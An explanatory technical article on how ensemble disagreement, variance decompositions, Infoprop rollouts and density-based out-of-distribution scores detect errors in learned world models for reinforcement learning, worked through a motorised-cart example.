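# Ensemble disagreement and out-of-distribution signals as detectors of world-model error in reinforcement learning

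## What is a learned world model, and when does it count as unreliable?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Some agents also learn a world model, usually a neural network, which predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. The agent can use these predictions to test actions before taking them, which saves time and avoids breaking hardware. No world model is right everywhere, and an agent that acts on a wrong prediction can fail badly. Researchers have proposed scores meant to detect unreliable predictions. Some compare the outputs of several models trained on the same task (an ensemble), some measure how far a situation lies from the training data, and others compare a prediction with what then happened.

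### From recorded experience to a model

The usual mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The function P is the transition dynamics. Each step also yields a reward r, a number that measures how good the step was. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. The agent tries to find a policy with a high expected return. Control engineers study the same problem using different terms, such as controls for actions and negative costs for rewards (Lee, 2026, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*).

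A motorised cart on a level track is a simple example. Its state is its velocity v, its action is the force F that the motor applies through the wheels, and a time step lasts a tenth of a second. The cart weighs 2 kilograms, so each step adds 0.05F metres per second to its velocity. Bumps in the track add a small random jolt, with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres per second. The wheels grip only up to 12 newtons; beyond that they spin, and the extra force doesn't accelerate the cart. The reward for a step is the new velocity minus 0.02 for every newton of force, a penalty for using electricity.

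The agent has a log of transitions but no access to these physical facts. Each transition records v, F and the next velocity. In this log, v stays between 0 and 3 metres per second and F between −10 and 10 newtons. To fit a world model P̂, the training program adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded next states as probable as possible under the model, which *RENEW* (2026) describes as typical for the field. For a model that outputs a bell curve of fixed width, this means minimising the squared prediction error. A good model fitted to the cart's log will come very close to v′ = v + 0.05F. Suppose that it also extends this straight line to forces that are not in the log, where no data contradict it.

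Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two ways to use the fitted model. The agent can plan at the moment of decision, as in model predictive control, where it searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted return, carries out the first action, observes the result and searches again. Or it can train its policy in the background on imagined transitions that the model generates. Dyna, an early design, mixed imagined and real experience. Dreamer 4, a much later one, fits a world model to 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play, trains a policy to imitate the players, and then improves that policy entirely inside the model.

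When the agent receives camera images instead of a velocity reading, predicting every pixel is slow and often wasteful. Many systems therefore use an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers called the latent state. The world model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.

### Model error and the edge of the data

Model error is the distance between what the world model predicts and what the environment does for the same state and action. For the cart, we can use the difference between the predicted and actual velocity. When the model and the environment are both probabilistic, theorists often use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

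These definitions apply to one-step predictions, which start from a real state. In a rollout, each of the model's outputs becomes its next input, so an error at one step can lead to states where later predictions are worse.

The support is the region of state-action pairs that the training data cover, and any pair outside it is out-of-distribution (OOD). A standing cart and a force of 5 newtons are both familiar, but a standing cart pushed with 40 newtons is OOD because of the force alone. A model can still predict correctly outside its support, as the cart's model does at 11 newtons because the wheels still grip. At 40 newtons it predicts a gain of 2 metres per second, but the real cart gains only 0.6, an error of 1.4. Errors can also occur inside the support if the network is too simple or its training stopped early.

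No model can fully predict how the bumps will affect the cart. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment itself, so more data does not reduce it. Not knowing what happens at 40 newtons is epistemic uncertainty, and a handful of trials at that force would remove most of it. A useful warning score should rise with epistemic uncertainty but not with aleatoric uncertainty.

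### Why optimisation finds the errors

Optimisation selects for wrong predictions, so an agent can't average over them as it could if they turned up at random. Suppose a hundred plans are all truly worth 10, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. On average, the best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 12.5, and the agent will pick it because of its error. The same thing happens in a single decision with the cart. When the cart starts from rest, the model predicts a reward of 1.2 for 40 newtons and 0.36 for 12 newtons, but the real rewards are −0.2 and 0.36. An agent that searches the model for the best force will choose 40 newtons, where the model's error is largest.

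Researchers call this model exploitation. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball et al., 2021) defines a policy as exploitative when the model greatly overestimates its return. The danger is greatest in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log and cannot collect more data. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) points out that no later experience will correct the mistake in this setting.

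Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give a stricter definition based on how policies are ranked. A model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the environment. They prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, every imperfect model is exploitable whenever the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or when all policies score the same in one of the two. The idea of the proof is geometric. If the model and the environment differ anywhere on which small changes improve a policy, then making one of the changes they differ on produces a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders.

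Taken alone, the theorem is less alarming than it sounds, since a reversal by a millionth of a point counts. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also ask when reversals larger than some tolerance ε can occur. With rewards between 0 and 1, and δ as the largest total variation distance over all states and actions, none can occur as long as the effective planning horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

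For ε = 1 and a model whose error never exceeds δ = 0.01, the guaranteed horizon is 11 steps. Because δ is the worst-case error, a model that is accurate for modest forces but very inaccurate at 40 newtons has a δ close to 1, and its guaranteed horizon shrinks to about 2 steps. One inaccurate region weakens the bound for the whole model, so it is important to know where that region is. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) builds on a bound that counts only the worst error where the agent uses the model, so an agent that avoids the inaccurate region keeps the better bound.

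Not every agent noticeably exploits its model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a simulated task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright, and found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step limited the errors, but warns that models of other environments may be less accurate.

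Model errors can also undermine safety filters. A common kind of filter assigns each state a value that measures how close the system will come to failure even if it takes the best possible actions from then on. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. Classical versions start from known equations of motion, and their guarantees hold for those equations. If the equations come from a learned model, the guarantee holds only where the model is accurate. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, stress that an optimistic model can predict harmless outcomes for unsafe actions and so delay the filter's intervention. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden zones. When they had the model predict what would happen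 if the car drove into that zone, the predicted car jumped back out to a safe spot, so training a filter on such predictions would not teach it to brake.

### Detection as a decision

A warning score is a number u(s,a) that should be high where the model error is high. To use it, an engineer must pick a threshold κ and treat every prediction with u above κ as unreliable. The engineer must also decide how large an error counts as wrong, which depends on the task. An error of 0.1 metres per second that hardly matters on an open track matters a great deal next to a wall.

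With both limits fixed, the detector can flag an accurate prediction (a false alarm) or let a wrong one pass (a missed detection). Lowering κ reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Seo and colleagues explain that in a safety filter, a strict threshold makes the robot overly cautious, while a loose one leaves it exposed to the situations the filter is meant to prevent.

Catching errors without raising many false alarms is harder when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, a detector that catches 40 of those errors and flags a tenth of the 950 accurate predictions raises 135 alarms, 95 of them false. An engineer who sees only that the detector catches 80 per cent of errors will be surprised by how often it raises false alarms.

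Two summary measures do not require choosing κ. Rank correlation measures whether predictions with higher scores also have larger errors. It is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen accurate one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Both measures require the true error, which a deployed agent does not have for actions it has only imagined. Lu and colleagues obtained the true error by loading states and actions from imagined rollouts into the simulator and recording what actually happened next.

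### Before the action and after it

The agent can compute some scores before it moves, because they need only the state and the proposed action. One is disagreement, the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Another is a density score. If the proposed action is to push the standing cart with 40 newtons, this score would reflect the 30-newton gap between that force and the nearest one in the log.

A surprise score measures how improbable the observed transition was under the model, so it can be computed only once the outcome is known. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), a robot's monitor divides the difference between the predicted and observed next state by the model's predicted standard deviation, so an error counts for less when the model predicted a wide range of outcomes. The monitor then averages the result over a window of time steps. If the cart's model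 has learned the size of the bumps and applies it at every force, a push of 40 newtons produces an error of 1.4 against a predicted standard deviation of 0.02, which gives a score of 70 standard deviations for that step.

A surprise score is available only after the push has happened, so it can protect only the actions that follow. It can't be computed inside a rollout, because an imagined action has no real outcome. But it measures observed error, whereas disagreement and density are indirect evidence of an error not yet seen and can miss it, for instance when a familiar action starts to have a new effect. Cao and Bansal chose observed error for this reason. Their filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image, and becomes more cautious as the gap widens.

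### Four uses of a score

An agent that learns inside its model can subtract a multiple of the score, u, from the reward, r. Yu and colleagues use r − λu, where λ sets the size of the penalty. If u equals the true error and λ is 1, the cart's predicted reward at 40 newtons drops from 1.2 to −0.2, and 12 newtons becomes the better choice, as it is in reality. A density score might spoil this result because 12 newtons also lies outside the log, so it would be penalised even though the model is right there. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return never exceeds the real one if u is at least as large as the model error everywhere and λ is suitably large. Their implementation uses the model's predicted variance for u, which does not come with this guarantee.

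The agent can also cut rollouts short. Frauenknecht and colleagues end a rollout when its uncertainty score crosses a threshold or when small uncertainties have added up over many steps. Yu and colleagues compare their penalty with MOReL, a method from the same year that also stops at a hard limit. They argue that a penalty, unlike a hard stop, lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

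For exploration, designers add the score to the reward instead of subtracting it, because an agent that is free to gather more data should go where its model is poor. *Worth Remembering* (2026) traces the use of prediction error for this purpose back to early work on curiosity in neural controllers. But raw prediction error can keep drawing the agent back to a bumpy stretch of track indefinitely, because the bumps stay unpredictable however often the cart crosses them. A score that measured only epistemic uncertainty would shrink as the agent gathered data there.

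Finally, a score can block actions or stop the system at run time. The filter of Seo and colleagues treats a transition whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold as a failure, alongside collisions and spills. If a proposed action leads towards either kind of failure, the filter replaces it with a fallback action. Detection errors do more harm here than in training. A false alarm during training in imagination discards a prediction, but on a working robot it interrupts the job, and a missed detection can wreck the robot. The fallback action may also be unreliable, because Seo and colleagues train the policy that supplies it inside the same world model whose errors it is meant to guard against.

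## How does an ensemble turn disagreement into a measure of ignorance?

Most disagreement scores start from a probabilistic ensemble, a set of separately trained networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) developed the method for regression and image classification in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used it as the world model of a planning agent called PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*.

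### Training the members

For the cart, each network takes a velocity and a force and outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a variance σ², which together describe a bell curve for the next velocity. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded outcomes. Leaving out a constant, a transition whose recorded next velocity is y adds

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

to the loss. The right-hand term grows when the mean misses the outcome, though a large predicted variance makes the miss cheaper. The left-hand term charges for that variance, so predicting a huge variance everywhere doesn't pay. If the mean misses by 0.1 metres per second, a predicted standard deviation of 0.02 gives a loss of 8.6, and one of 0.1 gives −1.8. Over many transitions, the cheapest variance is the average squared miss.

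When the state consists of several numbers, Chua and colleagues give each number its own mean and variance and add up the terms. Their networks predict the change in the state instead of the next state.

One such network can learn that some conditions are noisier than others, but its output doesn't show whether a different network could have fitted the same log equally well and predicted something else at 40 newtons. The designer finds this out by training several networks and comparing their predictions.

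The members usually share an architecture and a loss. They differ partly because each starts from its own random weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also show each member the data in a different random order. Chua and colleagues train each member on its own bootstrap sample, which is N draws with replacement from a log of N transitions, so some transitions repeat and others are left out. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried bootstrapping too, but it made their results worse. They point out that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct data points, and that deep networks tend to do better with more data.

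Both papers use five ensemble members. MBPO, an influential 2019 algorithm that trains a policy on short imagined rollouts, trains seven models and keeps the five that predict best on held-out data. Lu and colleagues note that the MBPO paper never explains this choice, which other researchers then adopted. MOReL, the offline method that stops at a hard limit, uses four.

### Why the members spread apart away from the data

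Near the data, the loss penalizes predictions that differ from the recorded outcomes, so all the members end up with similar predictions. Far from the data, the loss doesn't constrain the predictions, so differences caused by the random weights and samples remain. Chua and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with a wide gap in the middle. Two bootstrapped networks agreed near the points and tended to disagree far from them.

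A simplified version of the cart shows how small differences grow. Suppose each member is a straight line through the origin, so it predicts the gain in velocity as a slope times the force. Resampling and noise in the log give three members slopes of 0.049, 0.050 and 0.051. Their predictions span 0.01 metres per second at 5 newtons and 0.08 at 40 newtons, eight times as much. Neural networks can represent many more shapes than straight lines can, so their predictions can diverge faster.

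The same example shows why this is only a tendency. The range rises to 0.08 at 40 newtons, as it should, but it is far smaller than the model error of about 1.4 there because all three members assume that the wheels never slip. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a similar but harmless effect when they trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

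### Splitting the variance

To combine the members, imagine drawing one prediction from the ensemble. Pick one of the B members at random, then draw a next velocity y from its bell curve. Member i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², so the average of y² under that member is σᵢ² + μᵢ². Averaging over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ̄ gives the variance of the draw:

Var(y) = (1/B) Σ σᵢ² + [(1/B) Σ μᵢ² − μ̄²].

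The bracket is the variance of the members' means. This identity is the law of total variance, under which the total variance equals the mean of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Researchers usually interpret the first term as aleatoric uncertainty, since it is the average noise the members predict. They treat the second as epistemic uncertainty because the members would agree if the data were sufficient to determine the answer.

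Suppose five members predict mean next velocities of 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01 and 0.99 for some familiar velocity and force, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The aleatoric part, which is the predicted noise, is 0.05² = 0.0025. The means differ from their average of 1.00 by 0, 0.02, −0.02, 0.01 and −0.01, so the epistemic part is (0 + 0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0001)/5 = 0.0002. The total is 0.0027, of which 93 per cent is aleatoric. If the means lay ten times as far apart, the epistemic part would be a hundred times larger, 0.02, and would make up most of the total.

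Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation*, use only the epistemic part. They divide by one less than the number of members, the standard correction for a small sample, which turns 0.0002 into 0.00025. When their agent acts in the real environment, it adds a multiple of this score to each action's estimated value, so it favours actions on which the members disagree. When it learns from imagined transitions, it gives each one a weight that falls from 1 towards 0.5 as the score rises.

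### Other scores from the same ensemble

Designers have computed many other scores from the same means and variances. The table shows several that Lu and colleagues collected, along with the variance of the means and one further score, all computed for the five predictions above. P̂ᵢ is member i's bell curve. The formulas are for a state that is a single number. For longer states, differences become distances between vectors and variances become matrices.

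| Score | Formula | Value for the cart | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum predicted variance | largest σᵢ² | 0.0025 | aleatoric |
| Variance of the means | (1/B) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)² | 0.0002 | epistemic |
| Maximum pairwise difference | largest μᵢ − smallest μᵢ | 0.04 | epistemic |
| Ensemble standard deviation | √(mean of σᵢ² + variance of μᵢ) | 0.052 | both, added |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | variance over i of log P̂ᵢ(s′), with s′ drawn from one member | 0.001 if s′ = 1.00; 0.081 if s′ = 1.05 | both |
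| Leave-one-out KL divergence | KL(P̂ᵢ ‖ P̂₋ᵢ) for a random i | 0.002 if μᵢ = 1.00; 0.12 if μᵢ = 1.02 | both |
| Geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence | average over pairs of ½ KL(P̂ᵢ ‖ Gᵢⱼ) + ½ KL(P̂ⱼ ‖ Gᵢⱼ) | 0.025 | both, as a ratio |

The implementation by Yu and colleagues uses the maximum predicted variance as its penalty. This does not depend on disagreement, so it would still be 0.0025 if the five means moved ten times further apart. MOReL uses the maximum pairwise difference, which excludes predicted noise. The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the total variance, so it stays high on a noisy stretch of track.

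The variance of log-likelihoods comes from LOMPO, an offline method for agents that learn from images. LOMPO draws a possible next state from one member and scores it by the variance of the log-likelihoods that the members assign to it. For the cart, the score depends heavily on which state is drawn. A next velocity of 1.00 gives a score of 0.001, while 1.05, one predicted standard deviation away, gives a score about 70 times higher.

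The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when P and Q are identical. The leave-one-out score is the KL divergence of a randomly chosen member's prediction from P̂₋ᵢ, a single bell curve with the combined mean and variance of the other members' predictions. The score therefore varies by chance even for the same ensemble. Choosing the member at 1.02 instead of the one at 1.00 raises it more than fiftyfold.

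The geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two members at a time with a compromise distribution Gᵢⱼ. This distribution is the square root of the product of the members' two bell curves, rescaled so that the total probability is one. It is also a bell curve, and its mean lies closer to the mean of the member with the smaller variance. When both members predict the same variance σ², the divergence simplifies to (μᵢ − μⱼ)²/(8σ²), so the score measures squared disagreement relative to the noise variance. A gap of 0.04 between the two means scores a hundred times higher if both members predict a standard deviation of 0.005 than if they predict 0.05. This makes sense if noise would hide a small disagreement anyway, but it also makes the score depend on the accuracy of the predicted variances.

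Disagreement scores can also depend on the number of members. When Lu and colleagues varied it, scores built on a maximum shifted most, since each added member is another chance of an extreme value. The ensemble variance and standard deviation hardly changed. If the members' means follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest grows by about a third when an ensemble goes from five members to ten, with no change in what the members have learned about the environment. A threshold or penalty weight tuned for five members would then be wrong for ten.

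### Where the split goes wrong

The bumps on the cart's track have a standard deviation of 0.02, but the five members in the example predict 0.05. This can happen because the cheapest variance is the average squared miss, and a miss has two causes. If the true average outcome is f and the member predicts μ, then the cheapest variance is

σ²(true noise) + (f − μ)².

If the cart really reaches 1.046 on average, the optimal variance for the member that predicts 1.00 is 0.0004 + 0.0021 = 0.0025, the value in the example. The split would count all of this variance as noise, although 84 per cent of it is model error that more training could remove. The members' means have a standard deviation of only 0.014, about a third of the actual error. The loss can also make the problem worse, because its gradient with respect to the mean is proportional to (y − μ)/σ². Once a network has raised its variance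 in some region, it corrects its mean there more slowly.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show the effect on a one-dimensional problem with known noise. The curve wiggles quickly with almost no noise on the left of its range, and is simple with strong noise on the right. Regularisation, which favours simple functions to keep networks from memorising their data, prevented an ensemble from recovering the wiggles. As a result, the ensemble's estimates on the left were substantial for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth. The paper finds the same pattern on a real dataset, and finds that other methods of estimating uncertainty also inflate the aleatoric part.

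In an environment without noise, this defect is useful. The true noise is zero, so the variance that minimizes the loss is exactly the squared error of the mean. That may explain why the maximum predicted variance, which is supposed to measure noise, tracked model error fairly well when Lu and colleagues tested it on deterministic simulations. The same result isn't guaranteed in a noisy environment, such as a bumpy track.

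Even this explanation applies only near the training data, because no term in the loss controls the variance output outside the support. Chua and colleagues found that their network's variance sometimes collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity on unfamiliar inputs. They addressed this by keeping the output between the lowest and highest variance that the network had produced on its training data, and reported that it helped significantly. This prevents absurd values, but the variance at 40 newtons is still arbitrary within those limits. A score that divides by the variance, such as the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence, is especially sensitive to a collapse.

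A simpler weakness of the variance of the means is that it is calculated from very few numbers. For normally distributed means, an estimate from five members has a standard error of about 71 per cent of the true value. In one case in forty, the estimate is less than an eighth of the value a very large ensemble would give. With seven members the standard error falls to 58 per cent, and reducing it to 20 per cent would take about fifty. A threshold on a five-member score will therefore miss some predictions and flag others by chance.

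Jiménez and colleagues separate two reasons why a network's predictions could have come out differently. One is the randomness of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The other is the data, because a second log of the same length from the same track would contain different bumps. Members trained on one shared dataset vary only for the first reason, however many members the ensemble has. To measure the effect of both, the researchers drew 20 datasets from their artificial problem and trained ten networks on each. Those networks varied more than the members of a ten-network ensemble trained on a single dataset.

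Bootstrapping, as in PETS, tries to imitate the fresh datasets by resampling the existing one. In experiments by Jiménez and colleagues, bootstrapped ensembles still underestimated the full variation. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on what more data or a better model could fix, and checking separately for systematic errors on held-out data. The estimates do leave out some error, but they are not strict lower bounds for a single prediction, because five members can scatter widely by luck or disagree about a case that their average gets right.

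### Disputes over the split itself

Some researchers doubt that the two quantities measure what their names suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines irreducible uncertainty as whatever would remain in the model's predictions after training on infinite data, and reducible uncertainty as the rest. On this view, the mean of the members' variances only estimates the noise that will remain, and the estimate can be badly wrong. In the cart example, a flexible enough model trained on infinite data would predict the real variance of 0.0004. The reducible part of the total is then 0.0027 − 0.0004 = 0.0023, more than eleven times the ensemble's estimate of 0.0002.

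Bickford Smith and colleagues argue mainly in terms of entropy, another measure of spread, but they show that variance plays the same role when the loss is squared error. In their analysis, the epistemic term approximates how much the model would learn about its parameters from the next few observations, rather than how wrong a prediction is. This explains why the term has been useful for choosing what data to collect.

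*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reaches a related conclusion while trying to reconcile the many competing definitions. In its framework, a program can compute the aleatoric and epistemic terms from the model alone, but computing the term that compares the model with the world generally requires knowledge that nobody has. A planning agent needs that last term, and disagreement can substitute for it only if the two are correlated.

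Tests on classifiers, which predict categories instead of numbers, give mixed results. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites several studies in which the two estimates rise and fall together, so each adds little information to the other. It also describes epistemic uncertainty collapse, in which the epistemic estimate shrinks as networks get larger, even though the gaps in the training data remain. If the same happens in world models, enlarging the cart's networks could remove the warning at 40 newtons without making the predictions there more accurate.

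*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that epistemic estimators perform almost randomly when the data contain real noise. It also lists formal faults in the entropy-based split, such as an epistemic term that does not peak under complete ignorance, and adopts a variance-based split that avoids them. World models of continuous states already use variances, so their designers should worry more about the evidence on noise than about the formal faults. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) tested whether epistemic estimates have the right size and found none of the ensemble or Bayesian methods poorly calibrated, but it did so on a simple dataset, and a robot's dynamics are rarely that simple.

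### Infoprop: simulating only the noise

Despite these problems, an agent can use the split for more than a warning score. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) use it to change how the model generates imagined experience. In an ordinary rollout, the program picks a random member at each step and draws the next state from that member's bell curve. The imagined cart's motion therefore varies because of both the predicted bumps and the switching between members. A real cart's motion has only the first kind of variation, so imagined velocities vary too much, and the excess feeds into every later step. Their proposed mechanism, Infoprop, removes the variation caused by switching while keeping the predicted noise.

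It first merges the members into one bell curve with variance V and mean m:

1/V = (1/B) Σ 1/σᵢ²

m = V · (1/B) Σ μᵢ/σᵢ².

Each member is weighted by its precision, 1/σ², so members that predict less noise get more weight. A member with a standard deviation of 0.1 would count a quarter as much as one with 0.05. The merged curve is the geometric compromise from the Jensen-Shannon score, extended from two members to all of them. If the members' errors were independent, their precisions could be added, and five members together would be far more precise than one. Frauenknecht and colleagues average the precisions because nobody knows how strongly the errors are correlated. For the cart, V is therefore 0.0025 and m is 1.00.

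Next comes the disagreement D, the average squared distance of the members' means from m, which is 0.0002 here. The program then draws a sample from a random member as usual, say 1.06, and treats it as a noisy measurement of where the real cart would have gone. The correction is a Kalman update, the standard method for combining an estimate with an unreliable measurement. It moves from m towards the sample by a fraction

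K = V / (V + D),

which is 0.0025/0.0027 = 0.93. This gives a corrected mean of 1.056. Some doubt remains, with a variance of (1 − K)V = 0.000185, and the program draws the next state from a bell curve with this mean and variance. Across many samples, the drawn states have a total variance of K²(V + D) + (1 − K)V, which simplifies to V. The switching between members no longer adds anything.

The program could get the same one-step distribution by drawing directly from the merged curve, but the longer procedure also gives the remaining variance, which shows how much information about the real outcome is lost to the members' disagreement. If all members agree, D is 0, K is 1 and the sample determines the outcome exactly. If D rises to 0.02, the remaining variance rises from 0.000185 to 0.0022. Frauenknecht and colleagues convert this variance into entropy, which rises by 1.8 bits in this case.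 They prove that the information lost over a rollout is the sum of these entropies over its steps.

The entropies determine when a rollout stops. After each round of training, the program computes them for all the real transitions the agent has stored. A rollout ends if the entropy of one step exceeds the 99th percentile of these values. It also ends if the running total exceeds a hundred times the 1st percentile, roughly the loss from a hundred of the model's most precise steps. The program checks each number in the state separately and stops the rollout as soon as one number's entropy or running total exceeds its limit.

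Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that, in the region where they use the model, the predicted variance never falls below the real noise and the members' errors cancel out on average, so that their combined mean is right. They support these assumptions with a simulated random walk, in which rollouts from the method showed no substantial bias and varied slightly more than real ones. They also report similar behaviour on larger tasks.

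The biased cart from earlier shows how the first assumption can hold for the wrong reason. Its predicted variance of 0.0025 is above the real 0.0004 only because it includes the squared error of a mean that is off by 0.046. The second assumption is then false, and Infoprop would simulate the model error as if it came from bumps in the track. The stopping rule may not exclude such places, because it measures disagreement and the members agree there. The formula also works as a warning only if the first assumption holds. The remaining variance equals VD/(V + D), which is always smaller than V. If the variance outputs shrink toward zero on an unfamiliar input, the entropy drops sharply too, however widely the members disagree, and the rollout continues. Limits like those in PETS reduce this danger. Both assumptions matter more in the safety filter that researchers later built on the same decomposition.

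Infoprop improved the imagined data in tests on simulated robots. Frauenknecht and colleagues trained an agent for 120,000 steps on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, and compared rollouts from three methods. MBPO's rollouts spread widely within its usual 11 steps. MACURA, an earlier method from the same group that limits the uncertainty of each step but doesn't track the total across steps, did better with a cap of 10 steps. Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to real ones. When the researchers gave all three methods a limit of 100 steps, MACURA's rollouts also drifted, because its one-step check let small errors build up.

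On four robot tasks, with five training runs each, agents trained with Infoprop performed as well as MACURA's or better, and clearly outperformed MBPO's. Infoprop's rollouts were much longer on average on every task except Ant, a four-legged robot. On a fifth task, a simulated humanoid, learning became unstable late in training. The imagined data still matched the real data, so Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the network that estimates future rewards had overfitted. An experiment on Hopper supports this explanation. Lowering the one-step limit to the 97th percentile produced the cleanest data but unstable learning, while loosening it to the 99.99th percentile made learning steadier than the standard setting did. Learning was stable even with the strictest limit when the agent's own networks used layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale.

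## Can a density estimate of the training data flag unreliable predictions?

If every model in an ensemble omits wheel slip, their predictions at 40 newtons will agree, however wrong they are. A density score depends only on where the recorded states and actions lie, not on whether the models agree. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), which trains a policy for taking patients off heart pumps, explicitly assumes that the density of the training data determines how reliable the model is. On that view, density measures epistemic uncertainty but not noise in the environment.

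### How to compute a density score

Write x for a state-action pair, such as a velocity and a force. The simplest score is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the log, x₍ₖ₎:

u(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖.

With k above 1, a single stray record can't make a whole region seem well covered. Speed and force have different units, so the engineer has to rescale them before measuring distances, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation in the log. If the cart's log covers its ranges evenly, the standard deviations are 0.87 metres per second and 5.8 newtons, so a push of 40 newtons from rest lies 5.2 standard deviations from the nearest recorded force.

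Kernel density estimation, which the heart-pump paper uses, places a small bell curve K of width h on each of the N recorded pairs and averages them:

p(x) = (1/N) Σ K(x − xᵢ), u(x) = τ − log p(x),

where τ is the log-density below which a pair counts as unfamiliar. If h is too small, every new pair looks strange, and if it is too large, the estimate smooths over gaps in the data.

The Mahalanobis distance summarises the whole log by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

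u(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

If velocity and force are uncorrelated in the log, a stationary cart scores 1.9 at 5 newtons and 7.1 at 40. The score is based on a single ellipse fitted to the data, so it can't detect gaps inside that ellipse. If the log held only forces near −10 and 10 newtons, a force of 0 would get the lowest score even though it was never tried. Researchers often compute this distance on a network's features, the activations of its last hidden layer, instead of the raw input.

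A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses x into a short random code z and rebuilds it as x̂. It learns to do this on the training data, so the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² should be larger elsewhere. The same network also gives a lower bound on the density,

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's distribution over codes and p(z) is a standard bell curve.

A normalising flow gives the density itself. It is an invertible network f that maps the data onto a standard bell curve p_z, with

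log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. A continuous flow moves points gradually along a learned velocity field g, from z(0) in the bell curve to z(1) = x, and an integral replaces the determinant:

log p(x) = log p₀(z(0)) − ∫₀¹ Tr(∂g/∂z) dt.

Flow matching trains g by fitting it to the directions of simple paths from noise to data. In *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a flow trained this way clearly separated four clusters of data from the empty space between them. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, produced good samples, but its lower bound hardly separated the clusters from the empty space.

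Random network distillation scores how unfamiliar an input is without estimating a density. It trains a network ĝ on the log to copy the outputs of a second network g, whose weights are random and fixed. The score is ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖². Training doesn't constrain ĝ to match g away from the log, which is also why ensemble members diverge there. Bumps in the track don't raise the score because g always gives the same output for the same input.

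### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Some evidence from image classifiers supports using density to flag unreliable predictions. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) found that errors tended to occur where a density model of the classifier's features gave a low probability. But predictions can also be correct where the probability is low, and errors can occur where it is high.

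A model can be accurate far from its training data. The cart's log contains no velocity above 3 metres per second, but the rule v′ = v + 0.05F also holds at 6. The model makes no error on a cart coasting at 6 metres per second, although this input has a Mahalanobis distance of 5.2. A 20-newton push at 1.5 metres per second has a distance of only 3.5, but the model's prediction is wrong by 0.4 metres per second. Any threshold low enough to catch this error also falsely flags the coasting cart.

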